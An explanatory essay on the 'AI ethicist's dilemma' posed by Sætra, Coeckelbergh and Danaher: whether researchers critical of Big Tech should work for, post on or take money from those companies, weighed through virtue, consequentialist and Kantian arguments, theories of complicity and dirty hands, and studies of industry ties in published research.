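# The AI Ethicist's Dilemma: Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher on Working With Big Tech

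## What the dilemma is and who faces it

The AI ethicist's dilemma is a problem in applied ethics for researchers who study the moral problems that artificial intelligence raises, such as discrimination by automated systems or the loss of privacy, and who want to do something about them. The companies behind these problems often control the most effective means of doing so, such as large audiences, well-paid research posts and access to executives. An ethicist who uses those means may strengthen the companies. Henrik Skaug Sætra, Mark Coeckelbergh and John Danaher named the dilemma in *The AI ethicist's dilemma*, an article that the journal AI and Ethics published online on 8 December 2021 and in print in 2022.

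Sætra, a political scientist, was then an associate professor at Østfold University College in Norway, according to his AMLD conference profile, *Henrik Skaug Sætra*. He is now an associate professor at the University of Oslo and heads Pathwais, a risk-management venture, according to the podcast Pondering AI. Coeckelbergh has been professor of philosophy of media and technology at the University of Vienna since 2015, according to the university's page *Mark Coeckelbergh*. Danaher has taught law at the University of Galway in Ireland since 2014.

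In 2023 the three condensed the argument into a short viewpoint for computer scientists, *The AI Ethicist's Dirty Hands Problem*, in Communications of the ACM. The 2022 article is mostly about working for the companies and using their platforms, and it mentions research money only in passing. In the viewpoint the authors ask directly whether ethicists should take funding from Big Tech to promote its reform. Their example is Timnit Gebru, a researcher whom Google "seemingly forced out" after she co-wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Gebru founded an independent institute and called for AI ethics to separate from Big Tech. But the authors add that independent institutes and universities often take money from the same companies. A professor who has never applied to Google or opened a Twitter account may therefore still face the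 dilemma, because their research may depend on a technology company's grant.

### Big Tech and the system

Big Tech usually means the largest technology companies: Google, Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Apple and often Microsoft. Some lists add Netflix. The authors use the label loosely, since two of their main examples, Twitter (now X) and OpenAI, are on none of these lists.

Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher use "the system" to mean the companies together with the business models, laws and political arrangements that produce the harms. Their prime example is surveillance capitalism, Shoshana Zuboff's name for an economy built on collecting personal data and making money from it. They argue that abolishing Facebook would not end surveillance capitalism, because the business model and the laws that permit it would still be there for the next company.

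Ethics washing, a term modelled on greenwashing, means that a company puts on a show of ethical concern to avoid public anger or regulation without changing its conduct. Hiring a respected ethicist can be part of the show. Industry capture means that a research field comes to serve the companies it studies because they supply its money, jobs, data or access. It is slower than ethics washing and can happen without deceit.

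### When the dilemma arises

The dilemma arises when an ethicist's success in publicising a problem carries a high risk of making the problem harder to solve. A researcher who concludes that Twitter harms its users might build a following on Twitter to tell them so. The debate gives people one more reason to be there, and the company collects the advertising revenue and the data. Or she might write a book about the dangers of Amazon and link to the book's page on Amazon, which then earns money from every copy it sells to her readers. In the paper's third case, an ethicist who is deeply worried about the environmental and social effects of large language models considers a job at Google or OpenAI.

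That last case fits the definition less well than the others, because someone who joins OpenAI is not publicising anything and the job may even require silence. To cover it, the authors need a second, looser formulation, in which the best way to achieve the ethicist's goal seems to involve supporting what she wants to correct, or doing the opposite of what she preaches. This wording brings in hypocrisy, which is a separate complaint because a hypocritical critic can still get the law changed.

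The first condition Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher set for the dilemma is that the ethicist must feel obliged to act. They say that seeing a need for change does not by itself create a duty to bring it about. A scholar who documents how social media polarise voters, and who sincerely thinks parliament should provide the remedy, can post her findings wherever she likes without facing the dilemma.

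She must also be cause-maximising, meaning she wants the problem solved more than she wants power or fame. Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher adapt the idea from public choice theory, a school of political economy that often models politicians as maximising their chances of re-election. Someone who mainly wants fame faces no dilemma, because criticising Twitter on Twitter brings her attention.

Finally, the problem must be structural, rooted in institutions, human psychology or the technology itself, so that a small fix won't solve it. If an app shares users' locations because of a badly chosen default setting, and the company agrees that this is a mistake, an ethicist can call the company and have it changed without needing moral philosophy.

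This condition matters more than its brief treatment suggests. The authors concede that others might see the harms of AI as isolated faults, and then assume that they are structural. But their list of problems includes monopoly power and surveillance, which no single engineering team could fix, as well as biased algorithms and the carbon footprint of computing, which a company can at least reduce. The paper does not refute an ethicist who thinks a company can reduce the particular problem she works on. She falls outside its definition of the dilemma and can still argue for taking the job.

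The definition also depends on an unlisted condition, that the companies' channels are much better than the alternatives. This is not always true for established academics. Coeckelbergh has sat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, and in 2023 all three authors signed an article in the Norwegian newspaper Morgenbladet, which is listed on the University of Oslo's *Henrik Skaug Sætra* page. A doctoral student has neither option, as the authors recognise when they discuss individual circumstances. They note that many early-career researchers regard Twitter and LinkedIn as crucial for getting noticed and finding work.

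In that passage, however, the authors slip from the dilemma they defined into a different one. They describe researchers who need publications, citations and a monthly income, and conclude that there is a dilemma in balancing one's commitments against one's career. Many people do face that conflict, and it deserves sympathy, but it is between the cause and the self, and the authors had set it aside when they assumed an ethicist who puts the cause first. A researcher with tenure, savings and no ambition would still face the dilemma they define.

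### Tobacco, oil and the zoo

People in other fields have faced similar choices about whether to gain influence by working for an organization that causes the problem they want to solve. An environmental ethicist might become the ethics officer of an oil company to gain access to its executives and resources. An animal advocate might work at a zoo to improve the lives of particular animals in captivity.

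Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher argue that AI is different because of who owns the means of communication. A tobacco company's power rests on resources and networks that have little to do with how the public learns about smoking. Big Tech has the resources and also runs much of the infrastructure that anyone would use to warn the public about it. Their closest comparison is a climate ethicist who is offered a job by an oil company, along with a company car and a private jet that would help her spread her message widely but would run on the company's fuel.

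The contrast with tobacco holds for platforms but much less for employment. An ethicist on OpenAI's payroll is in roughly the same position as the ethics officer at the oil company, and Big Tech's ownership of the channels makes little difference. It also matters which company she criticises, since a Twitter thread about the faults of OpenAI's models does not obviously help OpenAI. The thread strengthens the opponent only if the opponent is the whole system, which is one reason the authors need to define the opponent so broadly.

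### Is it a moral dilemma?

Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher call their problem "a proper moral dilemma". In the strict philosophical sense, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, an agent faces a moral dilemma when she is morally required to do each of two things, can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. She therefore fails morally whatever she does. One standard example comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children he will kill. In the other, from Jean-Paul Sartre, a student in wartime believes that he must both stay with his mother, who has no other comfort, and leave to fight the Germans.

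As the authors first describe the situation, the ethicist has only one duty, to counter the harm. Posting on Twitter and staying off it are rival ways of doing so. Let *a* be the amount by which posting raises the chance of a remedy by reaching readers, and *b* the amount by which it lowers that chance by strengthening the company. A purely cause-maximising ethicist should post if *a* is greater than *b* and abstain if it is smaller. For one user among millions, *b* may be tiny, but nobody knows either quantity precisely, so the decision is hard for factual reasons.

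Read literally, the definition could even resolve the dilemma. If successfully publicising a problem probably makes a remedy less likely, someone who cares only about the remedy should stop publicising it that way. She hesitates because the alternative looks bad too. In their conclusion, the authors describe the choice as one between strengthening the system and possibly achieving nothing. Both prospects are poor, but one is presumably less bad than the other.

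Philosophers call a conflict epistemic when one requirement takes priority but the agent cannot tell which. Some say Sartre's student faces this kind of conflict, because he would know what to do if he knew how much difference he would make as a soldier. Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher follow the "ethical cycle", a five-step procedure by Van de Poel and Royakkers that starts with formulating the problem and ends with a morally acceptable action. A strict dilemma has no such action, so their choice of method suggests that they expect the ethicist's conflict to be epistemic.

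The title of the 2023 viewpoint refers to a different idea, the problem of "dirty hands." The political theorist Michael Walzer established the phrase in philosophy with *Political Action* (1973), taking it from a play by Sartre. Walzer imagined a decent candidate who can win an important election only by promising school-building contracts to a dishonest ward boss, and a new leader who orders the torture of a captured rebel to find bombs hidden in apartment buildings. Each may do exactly the right thing, judged by its results, and still be guilty of a wrong. The guilt matters to Walzer because he thinks we want the candidate to make the deal, and want this candidate in particular to make it because he knows it is wrong.

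Sætra and his co-authors do not take up this argument. Their Communications of the ACM viewpoint uses the phrase "dirty hands" only in its title and does not cite Walzer, whose article contains an objection to how they frame the dilemma. Walzer observes that someone who decides every case solely by circumstances and likely consequences will face difficult choices when the outcomes are uncertain, but can never face a moral dilemma. Dirty hands require acts that are wrong whatever they achieve. He thought that few people live by consequences alone, since we share moral rules and feel bound by them even when we break them for good reasons.

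Torture is plainly wrong in that sense, and a corrupt contract probably is too. Posting on Twitter looks more like the compromises that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* describes as disagreeable but not immoral, such as a leader giving a ministry to a coalition partner over a better-qualified colleague. Walzer later narrowed the idea so that only a threat to the survival of a whole community could justify dirty hands, and no AI ethicist's situation has met that standard.

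A closer parallel in the same entry comes from the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein, who studied aid agencies in refugee camps where armed factions exploit their food and medicine. If the agencies leave, they abandon people in need, and if they stay, they help to prolong the conflict. Rubenstein calls this "spattered hands" because the agencies do not intend the harm, which comes about through other people's actions. The critic on Facebook is in a similar position, at far lower stakes. She means to warn people, and the company makes money from her warning. The comparison fits an ethicist on the payroll less well, because the company chose to buy her work.

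The authors' claim can still be defended if we accept that the ethicist has duties besides advancing her cause. Their term "cause-maximising" rules out vanity and careerism, but an ethicist who puts the cause ahead of her career can still believe that some ways of serving it are wrong because they would make her complicit, that is, partly responsible for a harm through her support for those who cause it. The authors bring in duties of this sort when they judge the options by virtue and universal rules as well as by consequences. The ethicist then has two independent duties, to warn the public and to avoid complicity, and these can conflict.

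Even then, Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher write that ethicists who work outside the system can do so knowing "their moral conscience is clear". If that is right, one of the two options involves no wrongdoing and the strict definition fails again. To meet it, they would have to say that the outsider whom nobody hears has also failed in a duty, which is close to what Walzer says of the politician who keeps his hands clean and loses. So the strict dilemma applies to a fairly specific person, an ethicist who thinks it wrong to help Facebook gather her friends' data, whatever good may come of it, and who also owes the public a warning that she can give only through Facebook. An ethicist who judges her choice only by its results needs evidence about how much her presence there helps the company.

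## The arguments for working inside or outside the companies

Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher reduce the ethicist's options to two. An ethicist working inside seeks change by allying with Big Tech or using its platforms. A viewpoint by the three in *Communications of the ACM* adds taking Big Tech's money to this strategy. An ethicist working outside keeps her distance and looks for other sources of power, above all politics.

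The main attraction of working inside a company is power. An employee can talk to executives directly, which may work better than campaigning against them, and the job pays well. Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher argue that power is objectionable only when people use it illegitimately, and that an ethicist needs powerful allies somewhere because nobody changes a large system alone. But the company also has power over the ethicist. In one of their examples, an executive at Apple might silence or remove an employed ethicist who draws attention to the company's faults.

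### Parasites and accomplices

An ethicist working inside a company may be able to limit the damage, for example by becoming a "parasite", who takes what she can from the system and gives back nothing that would strengthen it. The idea comes from the French philosopher Michel Serres, whose book *The Parasite* plays on three meanings of the French word: a microbe, a guest who exchanges talk and flattery for dinner, and static on a line. In Steven Brown's summary of Serres, all three involve "taking without giving".

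This is hard to do on a social network, because talk is what the network sells. Unlike a dinner guest who gets a free meal for conversation, a critic who posts on Twitter supplies what brings other people there. Serres ultimately aims to show that the host feeds on his guests too. *Towards a Parasitic Ethics* retells a fable he uses, in which a country rat dines on food that a city rat took from a tax collector, who had taken it from the citizens. The 2022 article also rules out sabotage and requires the ethicist to respect user agreements, which usually include consent to data collection. An ethicist who follows these rules on Twitter therefore still benefits the company.

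The other refinement is "constructive complicity", a phrase from the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak. Sara de Jong applied it to women working for non-governmental organisations in her thesis, *Performing global citizenship* (2010), which drew on interviews with women in the global North whose work concerns gender. Critics accuse such organisations of continuing colonial habits, so these women work within power structures that they may also want to resist. Being constructively complicit means admitting one's part in such a structure and acting responsibly within it. Joe Parker, following Spivak, similarly recommends paying careful attention to unavoidable complicities.

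That is reasonable advice for a professor whose university stores its email on Google's servers. It helps less with a job offer, which she can decline, because it describes a frame of mind and doesn't specify when she should leave. It also doesn't protect her from being useful to the company. Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher warn that even a reflective insider runs a high risk of becoming an alibi. They also cite French Algerian liberals during the war of 1954 to 1962, whom others portrayed as complicit in colonial rule.

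### Keeping a distance

The argument for working outside the companies starts from the suspicion that insiders come to see problems as the company does. Sætra and his co-authors quote the American poet Audre Lorde: "The master's tools will never dismantle the master's house." They also cite a more careful version from Arne Næss, the Norwegian philosopher who founded deep ecology, a movement for radical change in how people treat the natural world. Næss thought ecologists must learn the language of economists to debate them, but risked becoming trapped in its logic. An ethicist inside a technology company may likewise spend her time on the technical details of existing products and stop asking whether the company should make them.

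Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher also worry, drawing on the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, that the system turns opposition into a form that doesn't threaten it. Some Marxists complain that social democracy prevented a revolution by pacifying the working class. Similarly, small reforms won by insiders might reduce the pressure for large ones and make things harder for the ethicists who stayed outside the companies.

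History supports the outside strategy better than Lorde's sentence or Næss's warning does. Governments regulate telephone operators, food producers and transport companies, and did not have to wait for those industries to reform themselves. Lorde's sentence is not evidence, and Næss warns of a risk that a careful person might manage.

An ethicist who works outside technology companies risks being marginalised. She may reach only a small circle of people who already agree with her, while those with power dismiss her as a crank. It is also hard to be fully independent of the companies, since they have close ties to governments and universities. She still needs allies, some of whom will probably have ties to the companies she is avoiding.

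### The charge of hypocrisy

To choose between the strategies, the authors apply three ethical theories in turn. They begin with virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person of integrity follows her own advice.
2. An ethicist who warns people about a platform while posting there does not follow hers.
3. Audiences judge a speaker's character as well as her reasons.
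4. So she shows a fault of character, and she also persuades fewer people.

One of Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher's examples is the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who attacks the surveillance economy in her book *Privacy is Power* and actively uses social media to promote her work. They allow that she could defend herself by saying that she shares only professional information, but answer that ethicists are role models of a sort and may draw others to a platform by being on it. They contrast her with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who wrote *Ten Arguments for Deleting Your Social Media Accounts Right Now* and has no known accounts.

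Whether the second premise holds depends on what the advice was. Lanier told readers to delete their accounts, so he would contradict himself by keeping one. Someone who argues that parliament should ban targeted advertising can stay on Twitter without contradiction, because they haven't told anyone to leave. Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher say that a privacy advocate who stays on a platform shows either that she is willing to harm others or that she does not believe her own argument. But she may believe it and regret the harm, and still think the warning justifies it.

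Hypocrisy also doesn't make a claim false. If Facebook damages its users' privacy, it does so whether or not the critic has an account. Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher grant this, which leaves the argument resting on the third premise, that audiences discount hypocrites. They support it with classical rhetoric and the criticism of Al Gore for flying in private jets to speak about climate change. The premise is plausible, but they don't estimate how much persuasiveness a critic loses. She has to weigh that loss against the readers she could reach only with an account, which makes the argument about results rather than character.

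### An inequality for the results

According to consequentialism, the second theory, whether an act is right depends on its outcomes. Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher argue that ethicists can reach more people by using the companies' power. A book that Amazon "buries", for instance, is unlikely to sell well. But they also argue that using a platform strengthens its owner, as in the Twitter example, and that a critic's presence makes the company look more acceptable. They conclude that the ethicist should stay away when the help she gives the company outweighs the awareness she raises.

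The authors give no formula, but we can reconstruct their test as an inequality. Let R(in) be the reform she can expect to achieve inside, R(out) the reform she can expect to achieve outside, and S the support she gives the system by going inside, measured as reform lost. She should go inside only if

R(in) − S > R(out).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that completely solving the problem is worth 100 points. A company offers an ethicist a job in which she has a 50% chance of winning a modest change worth 10 points, so R(in) is 5. Her work there would also support the system, which subtracts 1 point. If she stays outside, she has a 2% chance of bringing about a law that solves the whole problem, so R(out) is 2. She should take the job, because 5 − 1 is 4, which is more than 2.

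But if her chance of getting the law passed is 5%, R(out) is 5 and she should refuse. The answer changes at 4%, only two percentage points above the first guess. To have the same effect, the 50% figure would have to fall by twenty points, or the support she gives the company, which is supposed to be the subject of the dilemma, would have to triple. The answer therefore depends mostly on her small chance of a large political success, and hardly anyone could tell a 2% chance of that from a 5% one. The philosopher Shannon Vallor rejects consequentialism for new technologies because their consequences are "simply incalculable". Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher reply that we can go by the consequences we are able to know, but we mostly can't know this one.

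The choice also depends on how much the modest inside reform is worth. If it is worth less than 6 points, the job is the worse choice even at the original odds. Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher assume from the start that the problem is structural, which keeps the value of such a reform low. Anyone who accepts that assumption has already accepted much of their case for staying outside.

The inequality also treats the strategies as mutually exclusive. This is roughly right for a job, since few companies would let an employee campaign for laws against them. But a professor can both post on Twitter and advise a parliamentary committee, so she only needs to ask whether the posting does more good than harm.

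### One user, one job

The paper's second premise is true of users in general, but the harm from any single user looks tiny. X had about 238 million daily users in 2024, according to Sætra's later article *To Post or Not to Post* (2025). An ethicist with 10,000 followers, all of them active every day, would reach about 0.004% of that audience, and most of her followers would be there without her. Her warning may not achieve much either, but it reaches people who might act on it, while her departure would hardly affect the company's income.

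An employee contributes more, but she may be replaceable. The British philosopher Bernard Williams illustrated the problem with a case in *Against Utilitarianism*. George, a chemist with poor health and small children, cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone likely to pursue the research with greater zeal. Utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that counts everyone's well-being, implies that George should accept. Williams objected that utilitarianism leaves out an idea closely connected with integrity, that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do.

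William MacAskill, in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), defended some morally controversial jobs on similar grounds. He imagines a graduate called Sophie who becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company so that she can give much of her salary to charity. Someone else would have done the same work and probably donated little, so her taking the job makes some people better off and nobody worse off. MacAskill grants, for the sake of argument, that George has a strong reason to refuse, but thinks many people who feel they have such a reason are mistaken. If a campaigner opposes oil companies only because she cares about the climate, and a job at one would help her protect it, her integrity doesn't require her to refuse. Friedrich Engels, for example, worked at a capitalist firm, and hated it, in order to support Karl Marx.

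This is a serious challenge to Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher, because the ethicist they describe puts her cause first, as Engels did. However, replaceability reduces the good she can do in the job as well as the harm, so an ethicist who argues that the company would only have hired somebody else needs to know what that person would have done. MacAskill himself points out that a charity worker who saves ten lives a week, and whose replacement would have saved nine, saves only one extra life a week. In the invented example above, suppose that the next candidate would give the company the same support and win four-fifths of the same reform. Her support for the company then makes no difference, but her own contribution inside drops from 5 points to 1, which is less than the 2 she expects outside. If the next candidate would win no reform, her contribution stays at 5 and she should take the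 job.

80,000 Hours, the careers organisation MacAskill co-founded, apologised in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) for having presented the replaceability argument too simply, including as a partial defence of harmful jobs. It explained that employers often leave a skilled post empty when their first choice declines, and that the first choice is often much better than the second. It also argued that someone who does a lot of harm in a job is still responsible for a lot of additional harm even if half of it would have happened anyway. The organisation added that most moral theories other than consequentialism forbid harming someone who is about to suffer the same harm anyway, for example by shooting a man just before a hitman does.

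### Complicity without making a difference

The 2022 article does not develop an answer to someone who says that she makes no difference. Sætra found one for *To Post or Not to Post* in the work of the Berkeley philosopher Christopher Kutz, whose book *Complicity* (2000) discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. As Peter Levine explains in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a thousand aircraft took part, with about 8,000 crew, and 999 aircraft would have killed just as many people. Every airman could truthfully say that he had made no difference, but if that excused him, nobody would be accountable for the destruction of the city.

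Kutz rejects that conclusion. Under his Complicity Principle, which Herlinde Pauer-Studer quotes in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), a person is responsible for other people's wrongs and harms if she intentionally takes part in them, even if her part did not change the outcome. Her intention to do her share of something a group is doing together links her to that outcome.

Two of Kutz's cases are close to the ethicist's. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them are used to make land mines. Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, works in a university laboratory on a technology with likely military uses, funded by the US Defense Department. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, so she shares in it whatever she tells herself. An ethicist on OpenAI's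 payroll is in much the same position as the engineer, and a professor with a grant from Google may be in Miriam's. Neither can excuse herself by saying that someone else would do the work, because the principle concerns what she joins, not what would have happened without her.

Pauer-Studer objects that intentions are too easy to redescribe. Some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no tension between their work and their principles. She would instead ask whether a person's account of their job makes sense given the rules and aims of the institution. This test is easier to apply to an employed ethicist. An ethicist whose company decides what she may publish cannot coherently call herself its independent critic, however sincere she is.

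The principle fits users of a platform much less well. In *Problematic Accountability*, a chapter of the same book, Kutz considers harms such as pollution, which many people cause by acting separately. Polluters do not intend to take part in a joint act of polluting, so "the usual basis for applying the Complicity Principle does not obtain". People who post on X are more like polluters than bomber crews. They use the same platform, but few share the aim of collecting data or spreading hatred. Sætra nonetheless calls himself and other users complicit, without discussing this limit.

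Kutz does offer something weaker for such cases, which Säde Hormio sets out in *Marginal participation, complicity, and agnotology* (2017). People who together sustain a shared way of life can be accountable for its side effects, as gun merchants are if they are routinely indifferent to the violence their trade leads to. An individual's choice also shows what she values, even when it changes nothing. But Kutz says that these symbolic reasons are not moral demands as such, though some people may hold themselves to them. An ethicist could leave X for such a reason, but she could not tell her colleagues that they must leave too.

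Brian Lawson, in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (2013), would extend Kutz's principle to people who take part knowingly, whatever they intend. That would include the ethicist, who knows the platform's harms well. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin hold that complicity requires an actual or potential causal contribution to someone else's wrong, and that it comes in degrees. On their view, which seems closer to the truth, an ethicist who writes policy for Facebook could be substantially complicit, while one who only posts there could be hardly complicit at all.

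Kutz has shown that "someone else would do it" is a bad excuse for an employee. But even where his principle applies, complicity is one reason against taking the job, and the ethicist still has to weigh it against her other reasons. Hormio, discussing a criticism by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, concludes that we can blame a bomber for taking part in the destruction of Dresden but not for destroying it. Levine thinks that those who took part owe regret, memory and self-scrutiny. An ethicist might owe all of these for working at Google and still be right to work there, if she achieves enough.

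### What if everyone did the same?

The authors' third test comes from deontology, the family of duty-based theories, and especially from Immanuel Kant. Its first premise is that we may act only on a rule that everyone could follow. The critic's rule is something like "use a harmful platform to warn people about it". The authors say that if everyone followed that rule, everyone would stay on the platform and nothing would improve, so the critic may not make an exception for herself.

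This sounds more like a forecast than like Kant's reasoning. In Kant's best-known example, a man borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep. If everyone did so, nobody would believe such promises, and his own would no longer get him the money. The critic's rule does not defeat itself in that way. If every critic of Twitter posted warnings there, people could still read them, and legislators might take more notice. Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher come closer to Kant in the 2023 viewpoint, where they say that a general rule of allying with Big Tech could be "self-undermining", because the ethicist's purpose would fail if everyone adopted it. But whether it would fail also depends on what would happen. If bad results are enough to disqualify a rule, the opposite rule faces the same objection, since a company that every ethicist refused to join would have no critics on its staff.

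Much also depends on how the ethicist words her rule. Hormio, discussing Kutz, notes that a polluter could easily accept a universal rule that allows people to pollute for gain only if their individual actions make no difference. A critic could qualify her rule in the same way. Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher would call her version consequentialism in disguise, which is fair, but their own argument is open to the same objection.

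Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher make a better Kantian argument more briefly. Kant held that we must never use other people merely as means. A critic who builds an audience on Facebook also helps the company collect data about her friends, and so uses them for her cause. This objection does not depend on how many people follow her example or on whether the campaign succeeds. It is weaker where her friends have consented, and most of them joined Facebook themselves, while some would gladly help. The argument works best for people who never agreed to anything, such as a friend without an account whose photograph she posts.

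### Do the three theories agree?

Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher conclude that the arguments from virtue, consequences and rules tend to converge on the view that ethicists should work both inside and outside the companies to some degree, with enough emphasis on working outside. The three theories don't reach this answer separately, which makes their agreement less impressive. The argument from virtue relies heavily on a predicted loss of credibility, and the argument from rules on a prediction of what would happen if everyone joined in. If these predictions are wrong, much of the case from all three theories fails.

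Even if working inside the companies did more good, part of the case against it would remain, because ethicists would still have a duty to live by their own advice and a duty not to use other people. Sætra returns to the three theories in *To Post or Not to Post*, where a consequentialist who expects to do more good by staying on X than by leaving has reason to stay, while someone who accepts Kant's principle must leave. The theories disagree when working from the inside would succeed. When it would fail, they all favor staying away, a conclusion that an ethicist who expects failure hardly needs moral philosophy to reach.

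The recommendation to combine the strategies has a similar difficulty. It suits a consequentialist, who can use each strategy wherever it does more good. But if a Kantian treats her friends merely as means by posting on Facebook, it is wrong for her to post there even if she also lobbies parliament.

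## Do ethicists legitimise the companies that hire or fund them?

Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher think that an ethicist who works for a company or uses its products legitimises it, meaning that she makes it look more acceptable than it would without her. She does this in addition to giving it her labour, her data or some advertising revenue. Her presence can suggest that the company isn't very bad, since someone who studies its harms is still willing to work there or use its products. And if she criticises the company while she is there, it can look open-minded for letting her, which weakens her criticism.

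Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher also claim that the companies make ethicists keep quiet, even those who are not on the payroll. An academic who attacks Microsoft may worry about missing out on a job there or an invitation to a conference it sponsors. Microsoft doesn't have to threaten her, because the organisers may avoid annoying a sponsor without being asked. The three also claim, following Næss's warning, that insiders drift towards minor problems.

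These claims conflict, because a company can't take credit for tolerating critics it silences. Together they are also hard to test, because an ethicist who stays quiet looks captured, while one who speaks out looks like proof of the company's tolerance. Only evidence about how other people see the company, rather than anything the ethicist does, could count against the charge that she legitimises her employer.

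### The virtue economy

Thao Phan and colleagues extended the idea of legitimation to describe a market, which they call an economy of virtue. Jaana Parviainen (2024) explains how this market works in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*. Technology companies need a reputation for good conduct but cannot produce one themselves, because people don't believe a company that praises itself. Universities employ respected scholars and need money. The companies therefore fund ethics research, sponsor conferences and hire ethicists, and in return gain some of the scholars' credibility.

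Some of the amounts that companies pay are public. In 2023, a company could pay $75,000 to sponsor the main academic conference on fairness in computing, in return for a spoken acknowledgement and a place for its logo. Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million in 2019 for a new AI ethics centre. Google gave Oxford at least £17 million in the 2010s, though most of it paid for technical research.

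On this account, the scholar is valuable to the company because she is independent, so the company has a reason not to interfere with her work. Phan and colleagues think the arrangement makes sense for researchers, who get the resources to criticise technology companies. But Parviainen also writes that companies can easily dismiss scholars who resist their business models, and a company that did this often would destroy the reputation it was paying for. The payments show that companies want to be associated with ethics, but not that funding a research centre in Munich has improved anyone's opinion of Facebook.

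The legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned against taking this suspicion too far. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), she used "ethics bashing" to describe how critics of corporate ethics had begun to dismiss ethics itself, treating moral philosophy as a public-relations tool, a substitute for politics or ivory-tower talk. She saw moral philosophy as a way to question any practice, including a company's decision to set up an ethics board. Someone who accuses Google of ethics washing is making a moral judgement and needs reasons for it.

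Bietti's argument defends ethics as a discipline more than it defends taking a job at a tech company. It gives us no reason to reject an argument merely because its author works at Google, but an ethicist can accept everything Bietti says and still think that joining Google would give the company undeserved credibility.

### Industry ties in published research

The most detailed evidence of capture comes from a neighbouring field, social media research. For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) collected 295 articles about social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They searched public records for ties between the 1,210 authors and Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted an article as having a tie if at least one author had worked for one of these companies, taken its money or collaborated with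 its employees in the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover.

By this measure, 49% of the articles had a tie, but a reader could have identified a tie from the published text in only 20%. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

The measure is broad, since it counts even one co-author who recently wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee. It also misses many ties. When the team checked the CVs of academics who had edited the articles, public records revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them. The team's own declaration suggests that such ties are common. Google and Meta had paid for two members' accommodation at conferences, and Microsoft had funded their research centre.

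Only 21% of the authors had a tie, and the top tenth accounted for 79% of the years of company support. But authors with six or more articles in the sample almost always had a tie, and editors with ties handled about a third of the articles that had an academic editor. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that four in five articles had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie. This estimate is less certain than the other figures because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named.

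Articles with ties to the companies received about twice as much attention as the rest in citations, news coverage and policy documents. This may be because the companies publicise the research, or because their data make larger and more interesting studies possible.

The finding most relevant to drift is that ties varied by topic. The team sorted the articles into five groups by the sources they cited. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harms caused by the platforms. In the other three groups, including mental health, the share of articles with ties was close to the overall figure.

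This gives some support to the claim that industry money steers a field away from questions about the product. It doesn't quite match the drift that Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher describe, because misinformation is not a minor problem. The research differs in whether it looks for the cause in the users or in the platform. The study also establishes only an association, as its authors acknowledge. Companies may change what researchers study, or they may support people who already study topics that suit them.

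An earlier article by some of the same researchers, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), makes the second explanation plausible. It describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose honest views already suit it, without interfering in their work. The grants help these scientists publish and win promotion, so their views become more prominent even though nobody has changed their mind. An ethicist funded by Google might therefore be right that the money has never influenced her, even if such funding has shifted her field in Google's favour.

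The same article compares the statistical standards that Meta's researchers used for good and bad effects. In one study of well-being, they accepted benefits at a lenient p-value threshold of 0.1. In a study of the 2020 US election, written with outside academics, they found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. Correcting for multiple comparisons raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, and the team treated the effect as not significant. The correction was defensible, but the result would still have been significant under the threshold used in the well-being study.

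The trend in industry funding is less clear for AI research as a whole. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, and counted those whose acknowledgements named a company as a funder. The share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The data end there, so it is too early to say that industry funding is declining. Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that companies are publishing elsewhere, as OpenAI did when it released its GPT-4 report on its own website.

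In Gnewuch and Ruas's sample, industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for unfunded papers. However, funding explains little of the variation in citations between individual papers. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 and treat it as 13.3% of the variation, but the correct share is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%. They also describe industry-funded work as insular because it tends to cite other industry-funded work, yet by their own measure, publicly funded and unfunded papers tend even more strongly to cite papers in their own funding category.

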